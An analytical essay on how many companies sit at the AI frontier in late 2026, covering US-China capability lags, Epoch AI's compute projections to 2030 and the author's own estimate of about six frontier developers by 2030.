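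The margins of error are several points wide, so the order of the three companies could be due to chance. The order also varies by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Goldstein and Salib counted nearly the same group early in 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind "and maybe xAI".

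A model is on the OECD's frontier if no cheaper model is at least as good. Suppose model A scores 60 and costs $10, B scores 50 and costs $2, and C scores 45 and costs $3. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not, because B is both better and cheaper. A company can therefore qualify with a cheap model of modest ability.

Training compute is a poor guide to ability. The 12 developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list include Inflection, which had already given up competing at the frontier, and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The list leaves out DeepSeek and Moonshot because training R1 and Kimi K2, their respective models, took only about 4 × 10²⁴ operations each. Raising the compute threshold to 10²⁶ operations leaves only xAI and Anthropic on the list, and Anthropic's place depends on a speculative estimate.

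The number of models has grown much faster than the number of developers. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the OECD's count of active language models rose from 22 to 453, and the average per developer rose from about two to almost ten. A forecast of how many models there will be is therefore a poor guide to how many companies will make them.

### Which companies are at or near the frontier?

The next table gives each company's latest available measurement. The measurements come from different tests and dates, so the table shows roughly where each developer stands and is not a ranking.

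| Developer | Country | Distance behind the leader | Model and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | None | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| Anthropic | United States | None | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
| Google | United States | About 2.5 months | Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 |
| Amazon | United States | About 6 months | Ergo, December 2026 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | United States | About level | Grok 4, July 2025 |
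| Moonshot AI | China | About 3 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | China | 6 to 7 months, in cybersecurity | GLM-5.3, October 2026 |
| DeepSeek | China | About 8 months | V4, released in April 2026 |
| Alibaba | China | About 5 months | Qwen3-Max, September 2025 |

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that these two models topped Epoch AI's index. Google had meanwhile released Gemini 4 Neon. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) called it an impressive improvement but still ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on its test of 206 professional tasks.

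The figures for Amazon and Moonshot come from Raschka, who compares open-weight models with the best proprietary ones. The figures for SpaceX and Alibaba are based on Epoch AI's index scores. Grok 4 scored 147.4 in July 2025, about the same as OpenAI's o3, but GPT-5 passed it a month later. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 that September, five months after o3 passed that level. Both scores are more than a year old, and either company may have gained or lost ground since.

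Meta is harder to classify. It has the means to compete, since Epoch AI tracks its compute alongside that of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceX, but it has yet to reach the frontier. In China, MiniMax, StepFun and ByteDance also train large models, though none of their models ranked as the country's best in any of the measurements here.

The leading Chinese developer changes often. In November 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model and noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the domestic frontier. DeepSeek V4 took the lead in spring 2026, and Moonshot regained it in July with Kimi K3. If one of these companies failed, it would probably set China back only a few months.

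### How far behind is China?

Analysts can measure a lag backwards or forwards. The backward lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's present level. The forward lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, so it has to be forecast. The two lags are equal only if the leader and follower keep improving at the same speed.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated both lags for Kimi K3. On an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding tasks, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier. On Epoch AI's broader index, a preliminary score of 155.5 put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The forward lag was longer. If the trend on Epoch AI's index continued, Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview in about March 2027, 11 months after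 Anthropic announced it in April 2026.

These results differ so much partly because K3 is much better at some things than others. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, K3 was the first Chinese model to lead a ranking based on people's comparisons of web pages built by models. It scored 1,679, against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5. But it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in a mathematics test, far behind the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking tasks. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* estimates that it is at least four months behind overall, with a best guess of six.

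News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford's AI Index. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported 6%, citing Bloomberg Intelligence, which had measured 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the year before. By October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3%.

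Converting percentages like these into months requires knowing how fast scores rise. Kimi K3's 155.5 is only 2.8% below Claude Fable 5's 160, but that gap represents about five months of progress. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the same two models would be 7.5% apart.

Measuring the gap in months has a similar weakness, because progress is faster in some months than in others. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months in early 2026, or eight points. At 14 points a year, eight points would take seven months, so the frontier must have been moving faster than usual. Mowshowitz similarly wrote of K3 that the lag was shorter than before "but the months are denser now".

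According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Raschka's estimate of three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro would be the smallest lag yet, although it comes from a different measure. Ahmed reported in November that the gap could grow to nine months. A fair summary for December 2026 is a lag of three to eight months, shorter in web design and everyday coding and longer in mathematics and cybersecurity.

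These figures all compare released models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. Chinese developers may also delay releasing their models, but the companies that publish their weights have less reason to. The true lag is therefore probably somewhat longer than measured.

### Epoch AI's projection to 2030

Epoch AI's May 2025 projection is the most detailed estimate of how many frontier models there will be. It uses six inputs and covers notable models, meaning those that set a record, attract many citations or users, cost a lot to train, or matter historically.

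The first three determine the size of the largest training run in each year:

compute = cost of the computing cluster × operations per second per dollar × training time.

At the start of 2025, the largest cluster cost about $3 billion. At roughly $36,000 for each H100, including its share of the server and network, that buys about 83,000 chips. If they run at 40% of their rated speed for 100 days, they perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, close to the 3.5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 3. In the median scenario, spending then triples each year, while operations per dollar rise by 30% and training time by 13%. The compute used in the largest training run therefore grows about 4.4-fold a year.

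The other three inputs determine how many models come near that size. The first is the number of notable models released in a year. The second is how training compute is distributed among them, based on data from 2010 to 2024, when most years had a few models near the largest run and many far smaller ones. The third is the number of models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, which Epoch AI uses to adjust the top end of that distribution. Epoch AI then draws models at random from the adjusted distribution and counts how many exceed each threshold.

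Three of the inputs vary between scenarios.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10²⁶ operations by early 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
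| Models above 10²⁶ operations by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The figure of 3 is the historical median. The figure of 11 assumes that growth continues at 11% a year, the rate since 2010, although Epoch AI calls that trend weak. The figure of 56 is 18% of 310, and Epoch AI chose 18% mainly to match the high end of the predictions its staff made in 2024. The aggressive scenario would also need about 700 gigawatts of power for training alone, as much as the highest forecast Epoch AI found for all AI data centres in 2030. It is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

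These are all counts of models, not developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33 models on the mid-2025 list over a little more than two years, or almost three a year each. At that rate, 11 models in 2030 would come from about four developers, 3 models from one, and 56 from about 20. Epoch AI itself assumes one or two developers in the conservative scenario. The conversion assumes that companies will keep releasing large models at the same pace, which they might not do if each training run costs many billions of dollars.

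Epoch AI tested its method by using only older data to predict how many models would exceed each threshold in 2024. The predictions were off by an average of 5 models with data up to 2022, and by 8.5 with data up to 2019. Errors of that size are large relative to a forecast of 11.

### Has the forecast for early 2027 come true?

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether 30 models have passed 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI has published estimates above that level for only three models: Grok 3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. The last two estimates are speculative. The total is below the 10 models Epoch expected by the start of 2026, and below the 10 that even the conservative scenario projected for early 2027.

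Secrecy probably explains most of the shortfall. Epoch AI lists the training compute of most leading models since 2025 as unknown. Its overview of AI trends still gives Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, even though it finds that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. The largest data centre Epoch knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has the computing power of 700,000 H100s. At 40% of its rated speed, it would perform 10²⁶ operations in about four days.

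But part of the shortfall may be real. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, the best model in the world when it came out, is only 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI may have built it without a bigger pretraining run, by using more compute for reinforcement learning or for the model's reasoning at the time of use. If other companies did the same, the number of very large runs would grow more slowly than the projection implies, while the number of strong models kept rising.

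### Forecasts that have already met the evidence

Earlier predictions have mostly underestimated the number of leading developers. Bommasani and colleagues expected OpenAI and Anthropic to struggle, but the two now share first place. Vipra and Korinek soon revised their warning that one company might dominate.

Predictions about China have been less one-sided. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. Kimi K3 took the lead in July 2026, but only in the ranking for web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. K3 was about five months behind on the broader index, slightly less than those estimates, but the headline greatly overstated how far China had caught up.

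The same blogger's forecasts depend heavily on the choice of index. If trends on the Artificial Analysis index continue, Moonshot will pass Anthropic in February 2027, and Chinese models as a group will pass American ones later that year. If trends on Epoch AI's index continue, neither will happen. scaling01 trusts Epoch AI's index more because the makers of the Artificial Analysis index chose its weights by hand.

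One of those trend lines has already proved misleading. In July, scaling01 placed Google behind the Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis index and thought Google's trend looked poor. Three months later, Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, nine points above the model Google had released in early September and about ten above scaling01's estimate for Kimi K3. A large company with plenty of chips can return to the frontier with a single release, so a developer's absence from the frontier for a few months is weak evidence about whether it will be there in 2030.

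### An estimate for 2030

The following estimate is a judgement, not a published forecast. An organisation counts as a frontier developer in 2030 if it pretrains its own models and has released one that matches the best model of six months earlier.

By that standard, there were about six frontier developers in December 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly qualify. Moonshot also qualifies, and Amazon does by a few days. Zhipu is borderline, but the estimate includes it because its lag is probably longer in cybersecurity than in other subjects. SpaceX, Meta and Alibaba might also qualify. A three-month limit would leave three developers and exclude Moonshot by about two days, while a one-year limit would give nine or ten.

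| | December 2026 | Best guess for 2030 | Likely range | What would lower it | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 4 | 2 to 6 | Less capital, mergers, self-improving AI, a single project | Abundant capital |
| China | 2 | 2 | 0 to 4 | A worse chip shortage, or Beijing giving the best chips to one company | More imported or domestic chips |
| Europe | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | – | A large, lasting subsidy |
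| Others | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | – | A subsidy, plus American permission to buy chips |
| World | 6 | 6 | 3 to 9 | | |

The American range comes from the entry model, in which the number of developers is √(S/F) − 1, where S is the size of the market and F is the fixed cost of competing. An S/F of 25 gives four developers, the current number. Revenue and costs have recently grown at about the same rate, and if that continued, the number would stay at four. If costs doubled relative to the market by 2030, S/F would fall to 12.5 and there would be room for only two developers. If the market instead doubled relative to costs, there would be room for six.

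The world range is narrower than the sum of the other ranges because the actual numbers are unlikely to all be at the low end or all at the high end. It should have about an 80% chance of containing the actual world total. Epoch AI's median scenario, converted to a number of developers, gives about four, which is within the range but below the best guess. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios fall outside the range.

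Capital is the biggest uncertainty in the United States. Epoch AI's conservative scenario combines low spending with very few developers, but Epoch AI says the two need not go together. If the leaders stopped building bigger clusters, followers could catch up more cheaply, and the number of developers within six months of the best might rise for a while. The number would fall if money ran out for everyone except the two or three companies with profits from other businesses.

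Each merger between frontier developers would reduce their number by one, probably for years. The mergers to watch for are between a developer that depends on outside money and a cloud company that already owns part of it.

The number of frontier developers in China depends mostly on chips. China's best developer is about three months inside the six-month limit, so the nine-month lag that Ahmed described would reduce the count to zero, though China would still have several capable developers. If China's chip supply grew as fast as America's, DeepSeek and Alibaba could come within the limit and bring the count to four.

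Self-improving AI could make the count misleading. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR measured, a developer six months behind has models that can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's can. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lag would leave it with models that can handle tasks only one sixty-fourth as long. Six companies might still be within six months of each other, but the leader would be so far ahead that a count of one or two would describe the situation better.

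A frontier developer in Europe or the other countries would need a subsidy of several billion dollars a year that begins soon and continues through changes of government. Mistral was almost 18 months behind in February 2026, so it would have to close a year of that gap while the leaders kept improving. The chance that Europe has a frontier developer in 2030 is perhaps one in ten, and about the same for the rest of the world. A joint project of several countries could belong in either row.

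A forced merger into one national project would reduce the number of American frontier developers to one, even if the market could support more. This seems unlikely by 2030, with perhaps a 1 in 20 chance, because it would require a law or an emergency order against some of the country's most valuable companies. A war over Taiwan or a disaster caused by AI would make it much more likely. China would probably keep at least one developer of its own, so the world would still have at least two unless both governments joined the same project.
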